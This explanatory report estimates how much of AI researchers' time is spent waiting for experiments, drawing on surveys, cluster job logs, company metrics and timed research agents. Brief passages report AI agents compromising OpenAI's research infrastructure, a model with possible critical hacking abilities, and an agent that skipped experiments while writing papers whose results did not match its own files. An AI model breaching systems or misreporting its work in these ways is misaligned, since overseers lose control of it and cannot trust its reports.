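Surveys can avoid most of the reliance on memory by using a phone or computer to ask people at random moments what they are doing right then. The share of answers that report being idle is an estimate of the share of time spent idle. Twenty researchers who each answer four prompts a day for five days would give 400 answers. If the true share were 20%, the estimate would usually fall within about four percentage points of it.

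The real uncertainty would be larger than that, because answers from the same person tend to be alike and twenty people is a small group. Researchers who are waiting for a run are also more likely to answer a prompt than those who are concentrating, which biases the estimate upward. The same prompt could ask whether any of the person's projects is stuck until a run finishes, which would give an estimate of blocking time during working hours.

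Screen recording doesn't rely on people's memory, but labeling the recordings takes a lot of work. Becker and colleagues had people label 143 hours of recordings, or about 51,000 ten-second intervals, which cover less than a month of one person's work. Software that logs which programs people use takes less work. In *The Work Life of Developers*, Meyer, Barton and colleagues used such software to log the computer use of 20 developers at four companies for an average of 11 working days each, and found that their work was highly fragmented.

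Fragmented work is hard to recall accurately at the end of a week. Activity logs and screen recordings both miss blocking time, so somebody would still have to ask the researcher about it, ideally the same evening.

Another approach is to count the steps in the work instead of asking people about it. Xin, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *How Developers Iterate on Machine Learning Workflows*, read 105 papers on applied machine learning and estimated how many rounds of changes lay behind each. They assumed that each round tested one change and that nobody tested the same change twice. A paper that compared three types of model and tuned four settings would count as five rounds of work on the model, two for the extra types and three for the extra settings.

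This count is a minimum, because authors leave out most of what failed, and it doesn't measure hours. But the number of rounds that had to follow one another determines the critical path, and a questionnaire about last week's hours can't supply that number. Even a rough count, combined with the usual length of a run, would give some idea of how long a project must take.

More recently, METR has tried to make time easier to measure by controlling the task. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had to speed up the same script, which gives a model some additional training. Participants had eight hours of "active human time" and were randomly assigned one of two AI models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to make the progress that those with Opus 4.6 made in eight.

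The budget counts only the hours in which a person is working, so presumably the clock stops while an agent or a test run continues unattended. This sensibly avoids the overlap problem if the aim is to measure how much human work AI saves, but it excludes waiting, much as Munson did in 2010. If runs take up most of the calendar time, a 1.8-fold saving in active hours could come with a much smaller saving in days.

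### No published figure for the leading companies

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a measurement of the share of time that researchers at leading AI companies spend waiting for experiments, under any of the four meanings of waiting. In 2024, Owen suggested recording researchers' screens, and METR did this a year later with programmers on open-source projects, but nobody appears to have published a similar study of the people who train large models.

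The most thorough outside study of one of these companies is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica, a small team worked over 11 weeks, looking at staff surveys, staffing figures, training compute records and the performance of unreleased models, and interviewing about 15 employees. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In May, METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

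A company with a good estimate of its researchers' waiting time might keep it private, because the figure would help competitors judge whether the company is short of chips or short of people. Or perhaps no company has measured it, since a manager who wants faster research can buy chips or shorten the queue without knowing the exact share of time spent waiting.

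## What do AI companies' own figures show?

AI companies have records of their agents, code and chips, so they can count things that outsiders have to ask about. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI published an unusually detailed set of such counts in the report cited earlier for its data on monitoring runs. Several of its figures are relevant to how much waiting there is and who does it, though none gives the share of time spent waiting.

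### OpenAI's figures for the summer of 2026

| Measure | Result | What OpenAI counted |
|---|---|---|
| Agent running time | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday by mid-August | Hours that coding agents ran, in units of eight hours, across the research organisation |
| Spending on agents | Over $600 a day for the median researcher | Agents' use of AI models, at the prices outside customers pay |
| Experiments per active experimenter | Higher in August 2026 than at any time since tracking began in January 2025 | Experiments divided by the number of people running them |
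| Kinds of agent work | Growth in every category, with a notable rise in monitoring runs | Agents' tokens, sorted by type of task |
| Human intervention | At least one in over half of successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours | Researchers' requests to agents, judged by another AI system |

OpenAI calls everyone in its research organisation a "researcher", including managers and the people who build its computing systems. Some of them rarely run experiments, so an average over all of them would understate how much time experimenters spend waiting.

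OpenAI's agent-workdays measure running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that spends them solving the problem. In Fortune, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) instead described the figure as more than three days of research output for every day that people work. The 3.1 workdays come to about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running round the clock for every person at work. A follow-up in November put the average at 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, or nearly two agents round the clock, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

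Some of those hours may be waiting, which took up at least a third of the agents' time in the VibeTraining-Bench tests. Waiting could account for a large part of the 25 hours if OpenAI counts an agent as running while it is paused for an experiment, or for none of them if OpenAI excludes pauses. Either way, the figure measures agents' time, and the person who launched the agents could have been reading results, sitting in a meeting or sleeping.

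Spending is a worse guide to waiting than running time is, because a paused agent generates no text and so costs almost nothing. According to Willison (2026), OpenAI's chart shows the median researcher's daily spending near zero in February, about $150 in June and roughly $600 in late August. Willison's best guess is that the steep rise in late July began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. A better model gives people a reason to delegate more, but their spending would be the same whether their experiments took an hour or a week.

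The number of experiments per person is more relevant, but it doesn't determine how long researchers are blocked. For example, a researcher might go from 10 runs a month to 20. Their blocking time would stay the same if each run took half as long, or if runs took as long as before but were done two at a time. It would double if runs took as long as before and had to be done one after another.

OpenAI's most important caveat about the rise in experiments is that its compute also grew a lot after 2025, as use of Codex, its coding agent, widened. More chips let people start more runs at once and shorten the queue, with or without agents. In September, OpenAI did not separate the effect of compute from that of Codex. It also expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink, much as the share of time spent waiting rises when the work around a run gets faster. At Anthropic, METR had records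 of training compute and was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain the acceleration it found, according to Lorica.

The rise in agents' monitoring work is counted in tokens, which are a poor measure of hours. An agent may write thousands of tokens for a new training script in a few minutes, then only a few short status reports while the script runs overnight. More frequent checks would also raise the monitoring total, even if the runs took no more time.

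When an agent needs human intervention, the agent waits for the person. If the researcher who has to correct it is in a meeting, its work may stop until the meeting ends. The 4 to 8 hours are an estimate of how long a person would need for the task, but Kahn reports them as the time the agents took, which could be very different. An agent might take half an hour over a coding job that would take a person six hours, or two days over a six-hour job that includes a long run.

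Researchers are probably spending less time waiting for colleagues' help. The Rundown AI reports that between March and October, the share of tasks agents completed without human help rose from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours. OpenAI's researchers had also changed what they delegated, so better models may not explain the whole rise. Researchers were posting fewer requests for technical help in one of OpenAI's main internal support channels, and one team had stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments, apparently because agents were answering questions that used to wait for a colleague.

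The section of the November follow-up headed "Where researchers allocate their time" is the first place to look for a company's own figure on waiting. It will help only if it lists waiting separately, which most time-use surveys don't.

### When OpenAI restricted its own experiments

In July and August 2026, OpenAI suddenly restricted some of its own training, which provides a rough natural test of whether researchers stand idle when they cannot run their planned experiments.

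On 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training (software that gives each job its own isolated environment). It brought the service back with much tighter rules. It also spent two weeks without running reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by attempting tasks and getting scores for them, on its latest models intended for release. Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rearranged their work.

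In the second step, on 7 August, OpenAI required its staff to run one model, Astra, in more secure environments, because early evidence suggested that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the allocation of GPUs to Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%. The allocation to other classes of model rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the loss.

These percentages are enough to estimate the size of the shift. If Astra-class work had 100 chips before 7 August, it lost about 59 of them, and the other work gained about 50, or 85% of what Astra-class work lost. Since those 50 chips were a 17.2% rise, the other work must have started with about 293. The total then fell by about 2%, from 393 chips to 384, and Astra-class work's share fell from about a quarter to about a tenth.

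The chips stayed in use, but the evidence about the researchers is weaker. OpenAI says the pattern is consistent with people moving some of their training and experiments to other models, and that it fits anecdotal reports of researchers finding other uses for the compute. But the scheduling program could have produced much of the same pattern without anyone changing their plans. If other teams already had runs in the queue, those runs would have started as soon as Astra's chips became free, and the people who gained chips may not have been the ones who lost their experiments.

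The Astra experiments were held up even if every affected researcher switched to another model within the hour. In that case the researchers would have had blocking time but no idle time, like the researcher with two projects. The 85% counts chips, so it doesn't mean that researchers can recover 85% of the time they lose when a run is blocked. The replacement work was probably also less valuable, since the teams had presumably been using Astra for a reason.

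The August figures suggest that OpenAI had a backlog. The other models took up about 50 of every 59 chips within a week, so there must have been runs waiting to start or runs that teams could easily make bigger. In a company with a backlog like that, some researchers spend time in the queue even when there are no restrictions.

The 59.2% fall is measured from the week before 7 August, which was unusual. Astra's allocation had already dropped because of the July restrictions, and most of the Astra compute between 20 July and 6 August went on testing the new safety and security measures. The experiments displaced by the fall were therefore partly tests of those measures.

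In July, when OpenAI shut down a service that much of its reinforcement learning presumably depended on, compute for that kind of training dropped sharply. By contrast, when it restricted one model, the chips moved to other models. Researchers can probably work around a blocked run quite easily, but much less so when the tools they share have stopped working. This comparison is only suggestive, because OpenAI doesn't report what the chips or the people did instead in July.

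### Task lists and their weights

OpenAI sorted its agents' work using a list of over sixty tasks that Epoch AI published in June 2026. Epoch AI compiled the list from published work and brainstorming because the US government's occupational database has only 15 tasks for the job closest to AI researcher, and some of them are too vague to track.

The list's "run" phase covers monitoring runs, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping models running reliably for users. Someone doing any of this work is busy, even if their colleagues are waiting for the result.

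Epoch AI rated each task from 0 to 5 by how much it thinks current AI systems automate the task. At 0, AI adds nothing, and at 3 it does large chunks under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, and at 5 it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI calls these ratings quite subjective.

Epoch AI's list doesn't weight tasks by how long they take. Epoch AI split a task if it expected AI to automate the parts at very different dates, so one entry could take a person five minutes and the next five weeks. If AI took over 30 of 60 tasks, half the list would be automated, but those tasks might fill 10% or 90% of a researcher's week.

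Weighting the tasks by time would still not account for waiting. That would require recording, for each task, the hours somebody works on it, the hours until its result is ready, and which other tasks have to finish first. Engineers who plan building projects keep records like these to find the critical path, but nobody seems to have kept them for the sixty tasks.

Anthropic has added time weights to a similar list. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes measuring how much of its AI research AI does, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its compute. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them under 542 headings, 378 of them at the most detailed level.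 Its AI model Claude then investigated how staff do each task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated the task was on Epoch AI's scale.

In August, Claude led 26% of the work (level 4), up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. The index weights tasks by human working time, as The Rundown AI notes, so it covers exactly the hours that people work.

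A run that needs little attention has almost no weight in the index. If a training run lasts 30 days and people spend 60 hours looking after it, it counts for 60 hours, although it holds up the next step for 720. If Claude took over all 60 hours, the index would rise but the run would still last 30 days. An index like this could reach 100% without any change in the time projects spend waiting for runs.

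### Anthropic's staff surveys

In August 2025 Anthropic also surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about how they used Claude. On average they said they used it for about 60% of their work and were about 50% more productive with it. Anthropic asked whether Claude had changed how much time they spent and how much they produced on various tasks, mostly coding tasks such as fixing errors and understanding existing code. It did not ask how long they waited for experiments.

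In that survey, staff said that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it, a figure METR cites as evidence that people use AI for less valuable work. If some of that extra work consists of experiments, it adds runs to the queue for the same chips. Researchers could then spend less time setting up each experiment but wait longer for it to start.

The system card for Claude Mythos, the document Anthropic published with that model, reports a later poll of roughly 130 staff on how much more productive the model made them. The typical answer was about four times. "Productive" could mean many things. A researcher who used to run one project and now runs four in parallel, with agents doing the coding, might reasonably answer "four times", even though each project could still take as long as before if runs make up most of it.

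Anthropic did not think its staff's answers meant that research as a whole was going four times faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes the company's estimate that doubling overall progress would take about ten times more uplift than it had observed. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, doubts this and thinks a far smaller gain would be enough. The two disagree largely about how much of the research depends on something other than people's labour, and no question in the poll would help settle this.

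Both surveys have the usual weaknesses of self-reports. When METR reviewed another Anthropic staff survey, one of its complaints was that the questions were too coarse. This is a particular problem for measuring waiting, because a single number for a person's whole job mixes the hours AI can shorten with the hours it can't. METR's own survey in spring 2026 was larger and more detailed than Anthropic's, as METR (2026) points out, and asked people to divide up their working time.

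METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic also drew on staff surveys, but METR says much of what the company redacted had several plausible interpretations. OpenAI surveyed 101 people for its November report, but the question The Rundown AI describes was about the value of AI agents. The median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents.

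### Could agents' logs record waiting?

Agents' logs could avoid many of these problems, since they record what happened and when. METR used 5,305 transcripts from January 2026 to estimate how much time Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saved the seven members of METR's technical staff who produced them.

For each day, METR divided the time the work would have taken without AI by the time the person actually spent. To estimate the time without AI, an AI model read a shortened transcript and judged how long an experienced engineer would need for the parts that succeeded. On average, its estimates were within a factor of two or three of 34 human estimates. To measure the time actually spent, METR used the transcripts to count every ten-minute window in which the person typed at least one message, counting each window only once if they were using several agents.

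The time saving ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person. METR treats this as a soft upper bound on the real gain, partly because people choose tasks that suit the agent. The person with the biggest saving had at least 2.3 main agents active on average, compared with 1.05 to 1.5 for the others.

The ten-minute rule is a sensible way to measure attention, and it removes nearly all the waiting. This invented log of one experiment shows how:

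| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:02 | Researcher asks the agent to test a change |
| 09:20 | Agent submits a run |
| 10:05 | Run starts |
| 13:05 | Run finishes |
| 13:10 | Agent reports the result |
| 14:31 | Researcher types the next instruction |

METR's method would count two windows, or 20 minutes, of an episode that lasted 5 hours and 29 minutes. The queue took 45 minutes and the run took three hours, together 68% of the total. There was then an 81-minute wait for the researcher, and the agent's work took 23 minutes.

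A log with these six times would measure how long one piece of work was blocked and how long a person took to respond to its result, both of which are hard to measure with surveys. It would not show whether the researcher was idle. Between 09:02 and 14:31 they could have been writing a paper, having lunch or doing nothing. The log also can't show whether the project depended on the run, since the researcher might have been working on another part of it with a different tool.

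METR's transcripts would probably contain less waiting than an AI company's, because its staff mostly evaluate models instead of training them. Even at a company that trains large models, an agent's transcript might show only that it submitted a job. Someone would have to match the transcript with the job scheduler's records to find out when the run started.

Public code is even less useful. Epoch AI adapted METR's method to Codex, which OpenAI develops in the open, and analysed 7,524 pull requests (proposed code changes that others can check before they go in) from April 2025 to June 2026. Three AI models estimated how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and Epoch AI used the middle estimate.

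Epoch AI then added up the estimated hours of work for each of 41 core contributors on each day. In the second quarter of 2026, the total exceeded 24 hours on 8% of contributor-days, up from 2% a year earlier. The earlier figure was about two of 101 contributor-days, so the size of the increase is uncertain. For a typical pull request, the highest of the three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest.

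Epoch AI told the models to leave out time spent waiting for code review and automated checks, because it wanted to count only hands-on engineering. The data would also leave out a day spent waiting for a test to finish, because a contributor-day exists only if the person's changes to the code fall on that day.

The code site records when someone proposes a change and when it is merged, and the gap includes waits for reviewers and checks. These delays would be a poor substitute for waits on training runs. Codex is a product that people use to write software, and a change to its code might need minutes of automated testing. The experiments behind the models that power Codex run on OpenAI's private clusters, where only the scheduling program keeps a complete record of when each run entered the queue, started and finished.

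## What do records of computing jobs show?

The scheduling program on a shared cluster, a group of linked machines, logs every job. These logs don't depend on people's memory, and several companies and universities have published theirs. They record queues and run lengths precisely, but they provide much less evidence of whether a delay held anyone up.

### How to read a log entry

A job is one request to the scheduling program and usually corresponds to one run. A job's record typically lists the times of submission, start and end, the number of chips, and the outcome (completed, cancelled or failed). The queueing delay is the time from submission to start, and the run length is the time from start to end. Multiplying the run length by the number of chips gives the GPU time.

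Suppose a researcher submits a job for four GPUs at 4 pm on Monday, and it starts at 6 pm and ends at 2 am. The queueing delay is two hours, the run length eight hours and the GPU time 32 hours. If the researcher works from nine to five, only one working hour passes before the result is ready. But if the project depends on this run, it makes no progress for 17 hours, because nobody reads the result until 9 am, and the log covers only the first ten of those hours.

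### Microsoft, Alibaba and Shanghai AI Laboratory

Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads*, studied 96,260 jobs that Microsoft staff ran on a cluster called Philly over 75 days in late 2017. The jobs took from minutes to weeks, and about 0.5% ran for more than a week. Waits in the queue were fairly short. In one of the largest user groups, 10% of single-GPU jobs and 25% of jobs that needed more than four GPUs waited ten minutes or more.

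Jobs that needed several GPUs often queued even when enough were free, because the free ones were scattered across different machines. This scattering caused about 80% of their waiting time. The rest came from user groups reaching their quotas.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's log is more relevant to current research, because its two clusters were used only to develop language models. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (Hu et al., 2024) covers the log from March to August 2023. The clusters had 4,704 GPUs in total. The median GPU job took two minutes, and fewer than 5% lasted more than a day.

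Hu and colleagues compared the Shanghai log with Philly and two logs from 2020, one from the Chinese company SenseTime and one from Alibaba. Alibaba's log covers 1.26 million jobs over two months. Users requested an average of 0.7 GPUs per job, which was possible because jobs could share chips. The median job lasted roughly 3 to 14 minutes in the three older logs, 1.7 to 7.2 times as long as in Shanghai.

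Most of the Shanghai jobs were short because they were evaluations, which test a partly trained model on a set of questions. In the newer cluster, evaluations made up 92.9% of jobs but used 0.8% of GPU time. Pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, made up 3.2% of jobs and used 94.0% of GPU time. Many other jobs were short because they crashed. About 40% of jobs failed, mostly because of coding or configuration mistakes that showed up early.

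### Two minutes or four days

With a distribution like this, the average run length depends almost entirely on the method of averaging. For example, an invented log of 100 jobs might contain 95 two-minute tests on one GPU each, four three-hour runs on eight GPUs each, and one 100-hour training run on 256 GPUs.

| Way of averaging | Run length | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Median over jobs | 2 minutes | How long does a typical job take? |
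| Mean over jobs | 69 minutes | What is the total running time divided by the number of jobs? |
| Weighted by running time | 87 hours | If I pick a random hour of running time, how long is the job it belongs to? |
| Weighted by GPU time | almost 100 hours | If I pick a random hour of GPU time, how long is the job it belongs to? |

The single large run would take up 87% of the time if all 100 jobs ran one after another, so the two-minute median doesn't show that AI researchers hardly wait. The last row is no better as a measure of waiting, because it gives an hour of the large run 256 times as much weight as an hour of two-minute tests, even though a run that blocks a researcher's work for an hour causes the same delay whether it uses one chip or 256.

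The Shanghai log also records long runs as several separate jobs. When hardware failed during pretraining, engineers restarted the model from its last saved copy, and the scheduler recorded a new job. A run that kept a team waiting for weeks can therefore appear as a series of jobs that each took less than a day.

Evaluations had the longest waits at the Shanghai laboratory, even though they were the shortest and smallest jobs. The laboratory reserved most of its chips for pretraining, and researchers usually submitted evaluations in large batches with low priority. Researchers could therefore wait much longer for an evaluation to start than for it to run. An average wait weighted by GPU time would miss this, because evaluations use so little GPU time.

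### Logs published in 2026

*Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026), a study from Princeton University, covers ten days of work on a cluster of 319 GPUs in autumn 2024, with 7,399 jobs from 150 users. The median wait in the queue was nearly two hours for jobs on one GPU and two days for jobs on several.

About half the jobs ran for less than two hours, and about a quarter for more than eight. A typical single-GPU job therefore queued for roughly as long as it ran. However, 14% of the jobs lasted under a minute and never used the GPU they had reserved, probably because of mistakes in the request. These jobs lower the median run length.

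These numbers probably don't apply well to AI researchers, because the two chemistry departments submitted 68% of the jobs and computer science only 4%. Users requested a single GPU for 95% of jobs, and Sheinberg and colleagues think the long queues may discourage people from requesting more. In that case the log understates the effect of queueing, since it doesn't include experiments that people gave up on.

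*SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes the log of a single AI project in Japan, whose language-model team had an 800-GPU cluster to itself. As in Shanghai, most jobs were small, but a few large ones took most of the GPU time. The mix shifted from large jobs to medium-sized ones as the team went from its first big training runs to refining the model. Logs from consecutive months of the same project could therefore look quite different.

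Alibaba has also released a new log, which *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) uses to study chips that jobs hold without doing useful work. The log includes each job's scheduling delay, so outsiders can calculate queue times. Big jobs are hard to place because only 30.8% of the machines could host a job that needs eight GPUs, and 7.5% could host one that needs sixteen.

Even a very large log can have big gaps in its record of delays. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (2026) used a public log of a working GPU system to study its electricity demand, and could match only 47.1% of 77.83 million execution records to a record of delay. That share jumped around day 108, at the same time as the delays themselves seemed to change. Anyone who plotted queues over time from this log might therefore mistake better record-keeping for a change in how long jobs waited.

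None of these logs comes from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, so they don't show how long researchers there queue.

### Was anyone waiting?

Calculating from a job log how much of their time researchers spend waiting would require knowing which jobs they were waiting for. This is difficult on the Jean Zay supercomputer in France, for example, where *How Much Does Submitting a Burst of Jobs Impact Waiting Time?* (2026) found that most long queueing delays came from bursts, in which one user submits many jobs at once.

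If a researcher submits 50 one-hour jobs together and the cluster runs five at a time, the jobs queue for 4.5 hours on average, and their delays total 225 hours. But the first results arrive after an hour and the whole set finishes after ten. A researcher who goes home after submitting the jobs has no idle time.

Logs also don't show which run a decision depended on. Some schedulers let users declare that one job must follow another, for example because it needs the first one's output. But the link that matters most for the critical path is usually a person who looks at a result and thinks of the next experiment. Two jobs submitted a day apart could be linked in this way or unrelated, and their log entries would look the same.

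A researcher watching a job's training curve may have the answer well before the job ends. Jeon and colleagues had data on the training progress of about 2,500 Philly jobs. In about 75% of those that finished normally, the error came within 0.1% of its lowest value in the first 40% of the training.

Users killed 13.5% of the Philly jobs, and those jobs used 38% of the GPU time. Some were probably failed experiments, and the researcher had presumably already learned enough from others. The records label both kinds "killed."

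### How many chips university researchers have

Surveys of academics fill some gaps in the logs because they cover many institutions and include experiments that never ran. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) polled researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language. It found that 62% had access to fewer than eight GPUs, and 57.4% had been unable to run experiments because they lacked compute.

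The average of roughly 49 GPUs per participant is also misleading, because 15 people accounted for 86% of the total, which was about 11,200.

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting computers in the cloud. One said that waits for GPUs could be "up to 2 to 3 days", and another said they were much longer before conference deadlines. The survey did not collect a waiting time from everyone, so it gives no average wait.

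Khandelwal and colleagues also worked out how long various models would take to train on this kind of hardware. The table gives their results for Pythia, a family of openly documented language models, on four GPUs. The A100 is the older of the two chips.

| Parameters in the model | Four A100s | Four H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 3 days | 2 days |
| 1 billion | 18 days | 8 days |
| 2.8 billion | 71 days | 31 days |
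| 6.9 billion | 170 days | 69 days |

The team estimated these figures by timing a few training steps and scaling up to a full run, so they leave out time lost to queues and crashes. They also assume the fastest software settings the team could find. With ordinary settings, the one-billion-parameter model would take 41 days on four A100s instead of 18.

Few academics train models like these from scratch. Only 17% of the respondents reported pretraining even models with under a billion parameters, while 70% to 80% used GPUs for lighter work, such as adapting an existing model. So the table mostly shows training runs that academics avoid. A researcher who picks a project to suit four GPUs may never wait long for a run, but has given up experiments that would have taken months.

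Later work suggests that the four-GPU figure has held up reasonably well. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, found a median of four GPUs in accepted papers on large general-purpose models. They also surveyed 229 first authors, whose projects took a median of 123 days. An 18-day run would take about 15% of such a project, or 30% if the team had to repeat it.

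The papers probably understate how much computing the research used. For 65 of the 140 papers that Hao and colleagues could check, the first author reported using more GPUs than the paper stated. Some respondents said they had run experiments that were left out of the paper.

Researchers have recently been moving to somewhat larger and faster setups. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined papers from leading language-processing conferences. Among those that gave a GPU count, the share using one or two fell from 49.5% in 2020 to 35.9% in 2025, when 11.7% used nine or more. But *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (November 2026) still relies on the 2024 survey's figures for what a typical academic can use.

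### Timing AI research agents

AI agents come closest to showing what remains of research when thinking is fast, and several studies timed them in 2026.

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), one agent redesigned an image-recognition model over about ten weeks. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three agents wrote 117 computer science papers from start to finish. The agent in *QuantumMatterExplorer* (2026) studied phases of matter by running physics simulations, and the agent in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) improved a system that gets AI players to cooperate in games. For contrast, *AgentCgroup* (2026) timed coding agents on ordinary software tasks.

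The table compares four of these studies with the tests described earlier in which agents had to improve a small language model.

| Study | Share of elapsed time | What the time went on |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, mathematics task | 76–91% | Waiting for training, and submitting and grading models |
| Zhang and colleagues | 67–83% | The whole experiments stage, including writing code |
| *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* | 59% | Test runs, mostly another AI model writing text |
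| *QuantumMatterExplorer* | 38–70% | Simulations |
| *AgentCgroup* | 13–24% | Running tools, such as software tests |

Peng and colleagues' records are most complete for the mathematics task, where at most 0.6% of any agent's time has no recorded activity. Records for other tasks were worse. Two of the 30 runs had no usable timings, and one of those had only labels such as "mid" and "last". The high shares partly reflect the fixed time limit. One agent chose how much data to train on so that the run would fit within the limit, and an agent that does this will tend to fill whatever time it has with training.

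Safdar and Saadeldin's agent, which had no such short deadline, submitted about 150 jobs. Excluding runs that stopped within five minutes, the median run took 2.5 hours. At 2.5 hours each, the remaining 130 or so runs would have filled 325 hours, or 19% of the ten weeks. The real total was probably higher, because some runs took days, the longest about six. The jobs also had to queue on a shared cluster.

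That agent also ran one experiment at a time. Safdar and Saadeldin required this so that they could tell which change had caused which result, and accepted that the work would take longer. Every run therefore delayed the rest of the work, and blocking time was about as high as it could be.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, a shorter time didn't always mean faster research. The agent Kimi Code averaged 4.1 hours per paper and Claude Code 13.0 hours, but Kimi Code was faster partly because it left out some experiments. 77% of its papers contained results or settings that did not match its own files, compared with 31% of Claude Code's.

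Tests took 59% of the project's time in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, and faster AI models could shorten most of that. In each test, a second AI model wrote strategies for the players, which took 86% to 97% of the test's time, and then a short simulation tried them out. The simulations therefore took only about 2% to 8% of the project's total time. Nearly all the rest was AI models generating text, so faster models would speed up almost the whole project.

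*QuantumMatterExplorer* compared different AI models in the same role. With a Qwen model, 61% of the time went on generating the model's text and 38% on simulations. With GPT-5.6-luna, text took 29% and simulations 70%, and the whole study took a third as long. Total simulation time therefore fell by about 40%, even though its share nearly doubled. Presumably GPT-5.6-luna chose fewer or shorter simulations, so the experiment time depended partly on the model's decisions.

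## How is a share of time turned into a limit on research speed?

Amdahl's law turns a share of a project's time into a limit on how much faster the project can go. The algebra is simple, but finding a share that fits the formula is much harder. Figures taken straight from surveys, job logs or an agent's records seldom fit.

### The formula

Suppose a project takes 100 days. People work on it for 80 of them, and on the other 20 nothing can happen until a run finishes. If AI systems do the people's part ten times faster, that part takes 8 days, but the runs still take 20. The project then takes 28 days, which makes it about 3.6 times faster.

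In general, let w be the share of the project that nobody can speed up, and let k be how many times faster the rest goes. The new length is w + (1 − w)/k of the old one, so:

speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/k)

As k grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/w. If w is 20%, the project can go at most five times faster, however capable the AI systems are.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to people working with AI agents and traces it to Amdahl's 1967 work on computers with many processors. The share w originally stood for the part of a computation that processors can't divide between them.

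Some writers instead give the share of the work that does speed up. In *Between Spark and Silicon*, Wang (2026) supposes that writing candidate designs makes up 20% of chip design work. If AI does that part 20 times faster, the whole job goes only 1.235 times faster, because w is 80%.

The table shows the speed-up for five values of w.

| Share that can't go faster (w) | Rest goes 10 times faster | Rest goes 30 times faster | Ceiling (1/w) |
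|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 | 12.2 | 20 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |

Small errors matter a lot when w is small. If a survey finds 5%, give or take two percentage points, the ceiling could be anywhere from 14 to 33. With the same error around 50%, the ceiling would only range from 1.9 to 2.1. A limited k reduces the effect. If the rest of the work goes 30 times faster, a share of 3% gives a speed-up of 16 and a share of 7% gives 9.9. Even so, someone who wants to rule out a tenfold speed-up needs to know whether the share is 5% or 10%, and none of the surveys described earlier is close to that accurate.

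### Three ceilings for one project

In the invented ten-day project, the researcher was idle for 7.5% of working hours. Runs held up the next step for 30% of working hours and were in progress for 37% of all hours. Using each share as w in the formula gives ceilings of 13, 3.3 and 2.7. Only 2.7 limits how much sooner the project could finish, because only the 37% is a share of the project's full length. It is a valid limit here because every run in this project holds up the next step and no two runs overlap.

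An estimate that starts from the idle share has to add the hours when the researcher did something else while the project was stuck. In the example there were 18 such hours, so blocking time during the working day was four times idle time. That factor can't be reused for other people, because it depends on how many projects they can switch between, so an estimate for them requires asking which projects were stuck and for how long.

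The next step is to convert working hours to wall-clock time. The 30% came to 24 hours. If no runs had continued overnight, they would be 10% of the project's 240 hours, and the ceiling would be 10. If a run had blocked the project through all ten nights, the blocked time would total 184 hours, or 77%, and the ceiling would be 1.3. A researcher who accurately reported being blocked for 30% of the working day could be in either situation, so the survey would also need questions about nights and weekends. If a weekend fell in the middle of the project and nothing ran over it, the project would last 288 hours and the ceiling would rise from 2.7 to 3.3.

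Much of the possible gain in this example comes from AI systems not needing sleep. An AI system that worked at human speed around the clock would finish the project in 144 hours, 1.7 times as fast as the researcher. If it also did the hands-on work 30 times faster, it would finish in about 90 hours, 2.7 times as fast as the researcher.

### From one person to a project

Most large projects have several people on them, and their waits don't simply add up. In another made-up example, two people work in parallel for most of a project:

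- The first has eight days of coding and two days of runs.
- The second has three days of preparing data and five days of runs.
- Afterwards they need two days together to combine the results.

The project takes 12 days. The second person finishes two days early, so the critical path goes through the first person's work. Only two of the 12 days on that path (17%) are spent on runs, which suggests a maximum speedup of six times.

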